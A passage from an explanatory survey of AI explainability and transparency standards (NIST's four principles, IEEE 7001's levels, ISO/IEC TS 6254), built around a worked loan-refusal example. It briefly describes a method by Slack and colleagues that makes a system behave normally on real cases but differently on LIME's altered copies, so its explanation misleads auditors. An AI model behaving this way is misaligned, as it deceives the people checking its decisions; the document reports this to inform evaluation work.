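A declarative explanation answers one fixed question, such as why the system made a decision. Most explanation methods in 2021 were declarative. In a one-way interaction, the person chooses the question. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask for more details or suggest a different question. The NIST team wrote that, to their knowledge, two-way interactions "do not yet exist".

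People can now ask a conversational language model why it gave an answer, challenge the reply, and get a clarifying question back. But the model generates its explanation in much the same way as it generated the answer, and the explanation may not match the computation that took place. Conversation has made the Meaningful principle much easier to meet, but Explanation Accuracy is as hard to meet as before.

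Lenders could reduce this problem by using a chatbot only as an interface to the scoring formula. Suppose the refused applicant asks what would happen if she cut her debt ratio to 0.20. The chatbot runs the formula, gets −0.2 and tells her she would still fail. It then asks whether her income is likely to rise, and calculates that she would just pass with an income of £45,000. The figures come from the model that makes the decision, so an auditor can check them.

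The same conversation could reveal the formula. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together may expose a company's intellectual property even when one would not, and they mention two-way interaction as a way this could happen. If the chatbot reported exact scores, a user could work out any formula of this type from four well-chosen sets of figures.

### How to measure an explanation

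Phillips and colleagues review how other researchers have tried to test meaningfulness and accuracy, but they don't propose a single test for either or set a pass mark.

One way to measure meaningfulness is to test whether people can use an explanation to predict what the system will do. NIST describes two versions of this test from Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and predict what the output would be if the input changed in a particular way.

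A lender could test its letters by asking readers whether the refused applicant would have passed with an income of £60,000. She would, with a score of 0.1. Readers told only that the missed payment counted most against her would have to guess, while those told about the £57,500 threshold should mostly answer correctly. The difference in correct answers would show how much more the second letter conveyed.

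Other researchers give people a task and measure how well they do it. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and compared those who saw only the reviews with those who also saw explanations from a machine learning model. This method shows whether an explanation is useful in practice, but the result also depends on how good the model is, since people may do worse with a clear explanation if it comes from a bad model.

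Researchers can also ask people to rate explanations, for example with an Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Ratings are easy to collect but seem the least suitable measure for a refused applicant, because a polite letter giving completely false reasons could score well.

For accuracy, one approach compares the explanation's predictions with the system's own, as in the earlier test of the lender's stated rule. Another changes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important and watches what happens to the output. Replacing each of the refused applicant's figures with the average gives:

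| Input changed to the average | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, from 1 to 0 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Debt ratio, from 0.30 to 0.20 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Income, from £40,000 to £35,000 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

An explanation that ranked the missed payment first and the debt ratio second would pass this test. Samek and colleagues ran a similar test on images, gradually deleting the pixels that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how much the classification score changed. Images are harder to test because a picture with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone could lower the score. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the system on the altered pictures before measuring its performance.

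Adebayo and colleagues measured how much a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model's decision, changed when the model changed. If two very different models produce the same map, the map can't be describing what either of them learned.

Some of these tests can be cheated. Phillips and colleagues cite a method by Slack and colleagues that makes a system behave normally on real cases but differently on the altered copies LIME creates. LIME's explanation then describes behaviour that no applicant encounters.

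The team offers no measure for Knowledge Limits because they knew of only limited work on it. That is a serious gap in a report meant to prepare the way for measurement. A tester could show the bird classifier a hundred apples and a hundred blurred birds and count how often it declined to name a species. The tester would also need clear pictures of birds, since a classifier that always declined would otherwise get full marks. Researchers have since run comparable tests on language models. Choosing the confidence threshold is harder than designing such a test, because a higher threshold prevents more mistakes but leaves more people without an answer.

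### How well people explain themselves

Phillips and colleagues then apply the same four principles to people's explanations of their own decisions and conclude that these explanations are "largely unreliable".

People can easily produce explanations, but doing so can make their decisions worse. With experience, much of a skilled person's judgement becomes automatic and hard to put into words. NIST gives lie detection as an example. People asked outright whether someone is lying are usually inaccurate, but they can do better when researchers infer their judgement from an indirect sorting task.

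Listeners often misunderstand expert explanations too. Jackson and colleagues studied how forensic scientists present evidence to juries and found that most types of explanation were misleading or easily caused confusion.

People do worst on Explanation Accuracy. In experiments on "choice blindness", a researcher secretly switches the option a person chose and then asks for the reasons. People often fail to notice and go on to justify a choice they never made. Researchers have found this even with people's own opinions. People are also inaccurate about which facial features they use to recognise someone, even when they recognise the face correctly.

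People are somewhat better at knowing their own limits. Although most misjudge how good they are at a task compared with others, their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is right. An eyewitness's confidence, for example, is informative if investigators ask about it soon after the event and haven't influenced the witness through questioning.

Phillips and colleagues offer human performance as a baseline but leave open whether machines should have to do better than people. The Harvard group had already conceded that people explain themselves inaccurately, and still recommended roughly the same standard for both. The evidence on choice blindness makes a shared standard hard to accept for Explanation Accuracy. If a loan officer's reasons may be a plausible story made up afterwards, software that also made up plausible stories would meet the human standard,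 and the applicant would still not know why the lender refused her.

A higher standard is also practical, since an engineer can rerun software's decision but not a loan officer's. For the Meaningful principle, though, people may be the right comparison, because an applicant who would understand a good loan officer's letter has little reason to need more from software.

These experiments are evidence against treating human review as a complete solution, though they don't show that every human explanation is worthless. Many of the experiments concern intuitive choices, and a loan officer who works through written criteria and records each step may be considerably more reliable. Even so, an officer who overrides the formula, or agrees with it, should have to record reasons that someone else can check.

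### Explanation and interpretation

Broniatowski, a member of the team, had published a companion report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367), in April 2021. The report argues that computer scientists often confuse explanation with interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation tells a person what the output means for their goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

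The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people store information both as exact details and as a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still makes a meaningful distinction. Getting the gist right takes background knowledge. Broniatowski imagines two programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless ones. One is right 52.4% of the time and the other only 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but an expert would see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer from the second would make it right 73.3% of the time.

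In another example, a model advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a patient with a respiratory infection. The explanation shows the symptoms, each multiplied by its weight, and the resulting 5–10% chance that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may cause unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria.

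The second version is much more useful to most patients, but it adds value judgements. Broniatowski's wording turns a chance of up to one in ten into "virtually nil". He accepts that an expert might still prescribe antibiotics to be safe, or because the patient is especially prone to bacterial infection. Whoever writes the interpretation has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, and a lender may not share a refused applicant's goals in the way that a doctor mostly shares a patient's.

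Broniatowski also discusses a rejected rental application. An explanation would give the model's coefficients and show that the applicant's probability of success fell below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant was rejected for lack of a rental history, which also shows what to do about it. Similarly, for the refused borrower, the calculation ending in −0.7 is an explanation, and "your missed payment and existing debts make you look like a risk to us" is an interpretation.

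These terms don't match the ones most computer scientists use. The lender's formula is an interpretable model in Rudin's sense, but on its own it gives many applicants no interpretation in Broniatowski's sense. In his terms, much of what the Meaningful principle requires is interpretation, and Explanation Accuracy mostly concerns explanation. This suggests that a lender could partly resolve the conflict between the two principles by sending the applicant a short interpretation and attaching the exact calculation for an adviser or regulator.

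More detail doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which a transparent model with few features did not make people's predictions more accurate, and may have made it harder for them to correct the model's mistakes because they had too much information to deal with.

Broniatowski continued this work with Reyna and colleagues in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), which sets out to measure the two properties separately with psychometric methods, the kind psychologists use to measure traits such as attitudes and abilities. If this works, a developer could learn whether users failed to understand how the system produced a result or what that result meant for them.

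### The AI Risk Management Framework and later changes

NISTIR 8312 noted that AI needed a general framework for managing risk, and NIST released one, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, government and civil society.

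NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups an organisation's work under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, privacy and fairness. It keeps Broniatowski's distinction, in which explainability refers to a system's mechanisms and interpretability to the meaning of its output in context. It also calls for organisations to document a system's knowledge limits. This is easier to audit than the original principle but is a weaker requirement, because a system can still score people with no credit history if the organisation has documented that it should not.

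NIST does not appear to have revised the four principles. Its explainability page, last changed in March 2026, still lists the September 2021 report as the final version and carries a notice that NIST no longer updates the page. The page still describes a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems, meant to clarify the field's terminology, as something NIST intends to produce.

NIST has given more attention to its AI Risk Management Framework. It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026, and is now revising the framework itself.

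## IEEE 7001: levels of transparency that can be tested

NIST did not specify how well an explanation must perform to pass. A working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, wrote IEEE 7001-2021, the Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems. It sets requirements that an assessor can judge as met or not met, without using scores.

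IEEE 7001 grew out of an ethics initiative that IEEE launched in 2016. One principle in the initiative's reports was that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. According to IEEE (2022), the organisation authorised the project in December 2016, its board approved the standard on 8 December 2021, and the standard was published on 4 March 2022. The chair, Alan Winfield, is a roboticist, and many of the requirements suit mobile machines better than systems that score applications. But the standard also covers software. GlobalSpec's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) reproduces the standard's statement of purpose, which includes the example of a credit-scoring system whose mistake prevents someone from getting a loan.

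Winfield and colleagues described the draft in July 2021. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes a draft from August 2021 and reports no significant changes in the published text that were relevant to its study of the levels for users.

### Transparency and explainability

Winfield and colleagues define transparency as the transfer of information from a system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the recipient. They define explainability as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making. Explainability is therefore a part of transparency, as it was for the EU expert group. A log that only an engineer can read may make a system more transparent without making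 it more explainable. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines both terms differently.

The August draft replaced "honest" with "truthful" and added a warning against information that is technically true but "framed in a way that leads to misapprehension". The warning goes further than the UK guidance, which rules out only false reasons. A letter to the refused applicant that named only her income would be true, since a higher income would have got her the loan, but it would hide the missed payment. However, the warning is only advice to designers, and none of the levels for users tests for such framing.

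### Five groups of people

The standard separates the designers and operators who apply it from the people it should benefit, who fall into five groups:

- Users need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why.
- Members of the public and bystanders need to know that they have met a machine, and what it records about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, if it learns, where the training data came from.
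- Accident investigators need a record of what happened and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on all of this, and may also want to see how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. A refused loan applicant could fall into more than one group, but an appendix on credit scoring, which Schor and colleagues reproduce, treats applicants as users. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) report in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that the users in the appendix on medical diagnosis are clinicians. The levels for users therefore help the person affected by a decision only when that person counts as a user.

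### The levels for end users

The working group's paper gives a shortened version of these levels for robots only. The August draft covers every kind of system.

| Level | Robots (paper, July 2021) | All systems (draft, August 2021) | What the lender might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Little or nothing | A bare refusal |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles | A leaflet naming the three inputs, with examples of people who pass and fail |
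| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A web page where visitors work through made-up applications |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A button beside the refusal that names the missed payment and the debt ratio |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A form that tells the applicant whether she would pass with an income of £60,000 |
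| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | An assistant that comments as she fills in the application, in as much detail as she wants |

Levels 1 and 2 provide only global explanations, so the applicant learns nothing about her own refusal until level 3. At level 4 she can ask about other circumstances, but she has to guess which ones to try. She might fail at £45,000 and again at £50,000 before passing at £60,000. Winikoff and colleagues list "what would I need to change?" among the questions that the medical appendix leaves out. A lender that told her the threshold was £57,500 would help her more, but the levels don't require this.

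The levels for users are not cumulative, so a lender can provide the button without the leaflet. The level numbers also aren't a very reliable guide to difficulty, although the draft describes each successive level as typically more challenging. In a survey by Schor and colleagues of people who design such systems, 16 out of 32 rated level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 12 out of 31 for level 4.

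### The levels for accident investigators

These levels are cumulative. Suppose a care robot knocks someone over in a corridor:

| Level | What the robot must have | What investigators might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recorder that can play back the situation around the robot before and during the accident | The robot drove into the person from behind |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements | Its sensors had detected something two seconds earlier, but the wheels kept turning |
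| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | It had decided to carry on to the kitchen |
| 4 | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions | It had taken the person for a curtain |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | How all these events fit together on one timeline |

Level 3 had a practical problem in 2021 because no logging standard existed for robots in general, although one did for cars. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of such a standard for discussion. It describes a device or software module that works like an aircraft's flight recorder.

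Level 4 is harder because logging requires access to the robot's internal processes. It would be easy for the lender's formula, since the software could store each input's contribution with every refusal. If the lender used a neural network, it would probably need a post-hoc explanation, and the log would be only as accurate as that explanation.

### Why each test is yes or no

Winfield and colleagues observed that people's understanding of a system depends on things an assessor can check, such as whether users have an interactive guide or investigators have a log of decisions. The working group therefore wrote each level as a property that is demonstrably present or absent, since transparency can't be measured with an instrument the way energy consumption can. It settled on five levels as a compromise between fine distinctions and clear ones.

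The group also had to decide whether a well-designed system of the time should score highly. It made level 1 easy to reach and set the higher levels beyond normal practice, including some that needed techniques still under research, to push designers to do better and to allow for advances in AI over the near and medium term. It ignored more distant possibilities, such as machine consciousness.

Some of those advances have arrived. A developer can now connect a language model to a product and use it to answer "why?" and "what if?" questions. This makes levels 3 and 4 much easier to meet formally but, as with NIST's principles, doesn't make the answers accurate.

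### Specifying a robot and assessing it afterwards

Designers can use the standard before or during development to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels a product should reach. An assessor can later carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels the product reaches and the evidence for each.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate specification with nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. After visiting healthcare sites, the company draws up these requirements:

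| Group | Levels | What nextVac plans |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A comprehensive manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and how the company validated it, and a simulation |
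| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three |

The company also explains why it stops at these levels. It says users don't need a "why?" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, which its lights and sounds indicate. The log doesn't need to include reasons because the robot's behaviours are limited and it doesn't learn. Writing down this reasoning may be the most useful part of the exercise, since a hospital can disagree before anyone builds the robot. For example, the hospital might want to know why a robot stopped in front of a fire door.

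The specification is only a plan, so an assessor would still have to examine the finished robot, read the manual and check that the log records decisions. Winfield and colleagues illustrate an assessment with another invented product, RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents and an online guide. It meets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It also meets level 2 for each of the three expert groups.

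An earlier ethical risk assessment found that the bear kept no data log, which would make accidents nearly impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added one. The risk assessment also found that a child might come to believe the bear cares about them. The manual warns parents about this and tells them how to reduce the risk. That warning is part of the evidence for level 1, but the transparency assessment doesn't check whether any child is less deceived.

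A product complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues accept that claiming compliance without giving further detail would therefore be misleading, and want companies to publish the level each product reaches for all five groups.

### A button that gives the wrong reason

Suppose the lender's button shows every refused applicant the message "You have not lived at your address for long enough." The formula doesn't use addresses, so this is false. But the function exists and its answer is brief and immediate, so an assessor who checked only for its presence would award level 3. A stricter assessor could refuse, because the definition of transparency excludes false information, but would need a way to detect the falsehood. NIST's report reviews several possible measures.

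Winikoff and colleagues criticise the standard's medical example because it requires answers to "why?" and "what if?" but no way of knowing whether those answers match the system's real reasons. Their own scoresheet covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them so. They also suggest finding two cases that the system treats differently and checking whether the explanation of one mentions only facts that are true of both. If the lender's button blamed only the missed payment, an assessor could point to an approved applicant with the same missed payment and debt ratio but an income of £60,000. The explanation would then fail the test, which seems strict because the missed payment was a real factor, but the failure would show the assessor that the explanation was incomplete.

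They applied the scoresheet to six systems, and two results show the problem with testing only for presence. ChatGPT, recommending activities for a trip, could answer many kinds of questions about its suggestions, but they found no information about any steps taken to make those answers reflect its actual reasons. A service robot kept a log taken directly from its planning software, so its explanations were reliable, but developers had to extract them by hand. ChatGPT would probably reach level 3 for users and the robot would not, even though only the robot's explanations could be relied on. So far only its creators have used the scoresheet, so it isn't yet clear whether other assessors would reach the same results.

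It can be hard to judge even whether a product has what a level requires. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, showing each of them one level and one scenario from the standard. One designer, asked about level 1, couldn't tell whether a product provided "accessible information", because the level doesn't specify who the users are or what they need to know. Four of the 22 thought their level suited the scenario, eleven thought it did under certain conditions, and seven thought it did not.

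All 11 designers who saw the credit-scoring scenario found the levels incomplete, unrealistic or unsuitable. One wanted applicants to learn what to do next. Another imagined a malicious engineer who had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and chose to give the most offensive one. The sample was small, mostly European and partly drawn from the lead author's contacts, so the proportions may not hold for designers in general, but the objections are still good.

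### Which level is enough

A level for one group can't be compared with the same level for another. Level 2 requires a data log for investigators but an ethical risk assessment for lawyers. A lender that earned level 4 for lawyers through excellent audit trails could truthfully advertise "level 4 transparency" while telling applicants nothing. Averaging the levels across the five groups would also be meaningless.

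The standard also doesn't set the level a given system needs. Winfield and colleagues advise designers to choose one through an ethical risk assessment, for which there is a British standard, BS 8611. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. Not fixing the level is sensible for a standard that covers both toys and cars, but it leaves the decision mostly to the company that would have to do the work.

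The appendices give some idea of which levels the working group thought suitable. The medical example gives clinicians levels 1 to 4, while the credit-scoring example gives loan applicants only levels 1 to 3. The stated reason is that applicants deserve a chance to understand their assessment and seek redress if it is wrong or unfair. Level 3 might be enough for that, but level 4 would help the refused applicant plan her next application, and a lender with a three-line formula could provide it very easily.

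A regulator could solve part of this problem by requiring levels 3 and 4 for everyone who applies for credit, and a bank could write the same requirement into its software supplier's contract. Either rule would be much more definite than the EU expert group's "suitable explanation", provided that someone also tested whether the answers were true.

### The authors' own limits, and the record of use

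Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the standard gives no detailed advice on how to build these features, and that some of the higher levels required techniques that were not ready. Systems that learn were particularly hard to verify. The group also discussed whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should interpret it for people, though interpretation can introduce errors and bias. It was sometimes unclear why a stakeholder group would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to test it.

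They also note that explanations can make people over-confident in a system, and that disclosure can conflict with security or privacy, as when RoboTED's explanations reveal something about the child who owns it. They still think systems that learn are worth assessing, because a low score shows what is missing. That is a reasonable defence, though a high score is harder to interpret.

The working group hoped that people would apply the standard to real systems and develop more specific versions for fields such as healthcare. There is little sign of either so far. IEEE's page for the standard lists no further projects by the group, and the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7001-2021*, has no use cases. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes one documented use, an experiment on how people interact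 with a robot. In one condition, the researchers followed the standard's specifications for users and bystanders by giving people more and better information and adding gestures and signs.

IEEE certifies AI systems through its CertifAIEd programme, whose criteria include transparency. But IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes IEEE 7001 as complementing that work, so a CertifAIEd mark isn't evidence that a system has reached any particular level of the standard.

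### IEEE's later work on explainable AI

On 15 February 2024, IEEE's board approved IEEE 2894-2024, a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. IEEE describes it as a blueprint for building, deploying and managing machine learning models. The guide defines explainable AI and describes the types of explanation method, when each is suitable and how to evaluate their performance. It could help a lender choose between methods such as SHAP and a counterfactual explanation, a choice that IEEE 7001 deliberately leaves to the designer. The guide is advisory and sets no compliance requirements.

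A separate project, P2976, aims to define when an AI system counts as explainable. IEEE's *P2976 XAI* gives an earlier title and a scope that included XML schemas, which specify how data is structured so that different programs can exchange it. According to IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the organisation authorised the project under its present title on 4 November 2025, and the scope no longer includes the schemas. The working group plans to set mandatory and optional requirements and to distinguish partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones.

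P2976 is still a project, so nobody can yet comply with it. There is some demand for such a definition. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an argument that a common model of explainability could help identify which aspects of it people can measure. But a label for the system might not tell an applicant much about the lender. A lender could use a three-line formula, which would be a strong candidate for "fully explainable", and still send a refusal with no reasons.

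## ISO/IEC TS 6254: a shared vocabulary and a guide to methods

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability and 29 related terms. IEEE's P2976 project may one day settle when an AI system counts as explainable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write information technology standards through a joint committee, whose AI subcommittee, SC 42, prepared TS 6254.

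TS stands for technical specification. ISO publishes one when a subject is still developing, or when its members can't yet agree on a full international standard. The German standards institute DIN lists ISO/IEC TS 6254 as a "pre-standard", and organisations follow it voluntarily. It describes methods of explanation and helps people choose among them. It has no levels like those in IEEE 7001 and no score that an explanation must reach, so a lender can't fail it, even by following its advice badly.

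According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, the project dates from February 2021. In the original statement of purpose, the overarching goal of explainability was to "improve the trustworthiness" of AI systems, but in the published text it is to "evaluate" their trustworthiness. This is an improvement, because a good explanation may show that people should trust a system less.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, expects the specification to make credit decisions clearer (*Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making*, 2025). BSI wrote this three weeks after the specification was published, too early for any evidence. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, while the UK and NIST guidance is free, and the price may slow the spread of a vocabulary meant to be shared.

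### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC defines an AI system as explainable if a particular group of people can use what it offers to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This behaviour includes statistical patterns across many decisions, so a bank that investigates why its AI system rejects more men than women is working on explainability, even if it never explains a decision to an individual applicant.

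TS 6254 treats transparency as separate from explainability and defines it as the relevant people receiving appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations and data sources. The EU expert group and IEEE both made explainability a part of transparency, so the meaning of "transparency" in a contract could depend on which document the two sides had read. ISO/IEC took its definition from an older standard and changed information "made available" to information "communicated". The new wording is slightly stricter, because a lender can make information available on a web page without any applicant seeing it.

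The specification also distinguishes two kinds of "black box": a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box, which nobody can read directly even with full access. The lender's three-line formula would be a closed box if the lender kept it secret, though anyone with access could read it. A large neural network that anyone can download is opaque but not closed. Having two terms is useful because, as the opening section explained, the two problems have different remedies.

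The UK guidance and ISO/IEC use "outcome" differently. In the UK guidance, an outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a result. ISO/IEC calls the result a "decision" and uses "outcomes" for all the options the system considered, so a loan application has two possible outcomes, approval and refusal.

### Rationale and justification

The most important distinction in TS 6254 is between two kinds of reason, rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, "based on which decisions are made". For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the system when it chose. A justification is information, or analysis, that is "sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes", with no assumption about what affected the system. An explanation expresses either one in a way people can understand.

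Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network but keeps a written policy of refusing anyone who has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 0.25. The network refuses the applicant, who has one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.30. The lender's letter gives those two facts and cites the policy. An engineer then changes the application and reruns the network:

| Change to the application | Network's decision |
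|---|---|
| None | Refuse |
| No missed payment | Refuse |
| Debt ratio cut to 0.10 | Refuse |
| Both of these changes | Refuse |
| A different postcode, and nothing else | Approve |

The letter is a sound justification because both facts are true and, under the policy, they are enough for a refusal. But the rationale involves the postcode, which the letter doesn't mention. If the applicant pays off her debts and waits for the missed payment to drop off her record, the network will refuse her again. And if the postcode stands in for ethnicity, the letter conceals unlawful discrimination.

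The letter is still an explanation under ISO/IEC's definition. The definition would exclude the false message about the applicant's address in the IEEE example, because the lender had no rule that a short stay at an address was enough for a refusal. But if the lender adopted such a rule, the same message would count as an explanation for anyone who had recently moved.

Justifications have legitimate uses. A mathematician can check a proof from an AI system line by line without knowing how the system found it. A radiologist who sees a tumour where the software marked one has grounds to accept the diagnosis, even if the software relied on something else in the image. Both can judge the answer independently. A justification is not enough for an applicant refused a loan, because she also wants to know how the lender treated her.

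ISO/IEC gives three examples of what explainability can achieve: finding out why a decision was wrong, checking that the system decided for the right reasons, and making people more confident in the system. The first two need a rationale, but a justification can serve the third, which is also where a misleading explanation does the most harm.

Other frameworks are stricter. NIST requires an explanation to correctly reflect the actual reason or process, and the EU's Court of Justice requires the procedure and principles "actually applied". A lender that sent only the policy letter would probably breach the EU rule while still meeting ISO/IEC's definition. *In Terms of Explainability*, which compares several academic definitions, proposes that an explanation must be correct by definition. That definition would be safer than ISO/IEC's in a law or contract that used the word "explanation" without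 further detail. Drafters can also use ISO/IEC's own terms and require a rationale.

### A legal meaning of justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that borrowers need a justification, but uses the word in another sense. Górski adapts a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist came to an idea, and the context of justification, which covers the grounds on which others should accept it. In Górski's view, technical methods such as SHAP concern only the context of discovery. They describe a system's internal logic, and a lender can send the results to borrowers who learn nothing useful from them. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without real effect.

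One of Górski's examples is an explanation in which being 55 contributed 40% towards a loan rejection. That rationale might be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the lender was entitled to count the borrower's age against them. A justification in Górski's sense would have to address that question, because it rests on legal, procedural and social norms. ISO/IEC requires only that the information be sufficient for the decision, so a bad or even unlawful lending policy could supply a justification in its sense.

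Górski bases the argument mainly on Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. That article entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski concludes that this right means Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring at all.

Górski's argument about what technical explanations leave out is persuasive because Górski wants borrowers to get both a technical explanation and a legal justification. A legal justification alone could be much like the postcode lender's letter.

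### Behavioural accuracy

TS 6254 also uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well an explanation matches what a system does. It defines this as the "adequacy between the outcomes to which the explanation leads and the actual decisions". A tester can measure it much like the Harvard group's local faithfulness, by counting how often the explanation and the system agree.

Suppose the neural network decides purely by postcode, and the lender tells everyone, "We refuse people who have missed a payment." A tester checks this against 1,000 past applications:

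| | Network refused | Network approved |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 180 | 20 |
| No missed payment | 30 | 770 |

The stated rule matches the network in 180 + 770 = 950 cases, so its behavioural accuracy is 95%. But the network does not use missed payments. The rule matches the network so often only because people who had missed payments mostly lived in the postcodes that the network rejects.

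The 50 mismatches would make a careful tester suspicious. But if missed payments and postcodes had coincided exactly in past cases, the score would have been 100% and the records would not have shown the problem. To find it, the tester would have had to invent an application with a missed payment and a favoured postcode. Since the definition refers to "actual decisions", a lender could argue that past cases are enough, but an auditor should insist on invented ones too.

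An explanation can also be true to the inner process and have almost no behavioural accuracy. "Income raises your score, while debt and missed payments lower it" describes the original formula correctly, but nobody can use it to predict who will get a loan without the weights and the pass mark. So an explanation with high behavioural accuracy isn't necessarily a rationale, and one with low accuracy may still be true.

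### Who wants an explanation, and why

ISO/IEC lists the groups who may want an explanation and stresses that they overlap. Developers want to find and fix faults. Service providers want to show that they comply with the law, and policy makers want to know what the available methods can do before they write rules. Other groups include auditors, evaluators, regulators, data providers and "AI subjects", ISO/IEC's term for the people a system affects.

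The specification describes AI users in more detail, noting that they may want reassurance that a system's decisions are appropriate, or a way to justify their own actions to others. A judge, for example, might first ask whether to use a tool that predicts the risk of releasing defendants on bail, and later ask how reliable its score is for a particular defendant. A doctor might consider overruling an unusual automated diagnosis, or might have to tell a patient about a serious illness. A biologist might hope to learn something new about the causes of a disease.

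ISO/IEC's loan example describes the applicant as an end user, although she seems to be an AI subject as well. IEEE 7001 has a similar ambiguity. The ISO/IEC specification covers AI subjects on one page, along with seven other groups, while its catalogue of methods takes up about 25 pages. It is meant for people who build and buy explanation software, so it would be unfair to expect it to read like the UK guidance.

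ISO/IEC TS 6254 suggests that explanations for end users emphasise things they can understand and control, which matters a great deal to applicants. Developers need explanations of a system's inner workings because they can change it, but end users usually can't. An explanation for end users can therefore "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to those inner workings.

For the original formula, this could produce a letter that shows the applicant how to qualify next time, by cutting her debt ratio to 0.16 or raising her income to £57,500, but leaves out the missed payment because she can't change it. If the missed payment was a clerical error, she would never find out, and she might spend a year paying off debts when a phone call would have been enough. The advice doesn't seem to account for facts that an applicant can't change but can correct.

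### From the first plan to retirement

Like the UK guidance, ISO/IEC TS 6254 starts before an organisation has built or bought its system. It covers explainability in eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

At several of these stages it separates building, testing and installing the explainability component, which is the part of the system that produces explanations, from using explanations to improve the rest of the work. While developing the loan system, the lender would write software that turns a score into reasons. Its engineers could also use those reasons, and might notice the reliance on postcodes before the system refused anyone. The hospital in Lipton's pneumonia example most needed to use explanations in this second way, because it had to find the fault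 in the strange rule about asthma before any patient asked for an explanation.

The later stages are easy to neglect. When the lender refits its model to new data, an explanation method that worked well on the old model may not work as well on the new one, so the lender should test it again. When the lender retires the system, people it refused the month before may still want to challenge the decision. The lender would need to keep the model and records long enough to answer them.

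### Describing the need and choosing a method

ISO/IEC then provides headings for describing what a particular reader needs. A lender could turn the main ones into questions:

- **Audience.** How much does the reader know about credit, and about statistics?
- **Activity.** Is the reader contesting a refusal, auditing the lender or looking for a bug?
- **Scope.** Does the reader need reasons for one decision, or an account of the whole model?
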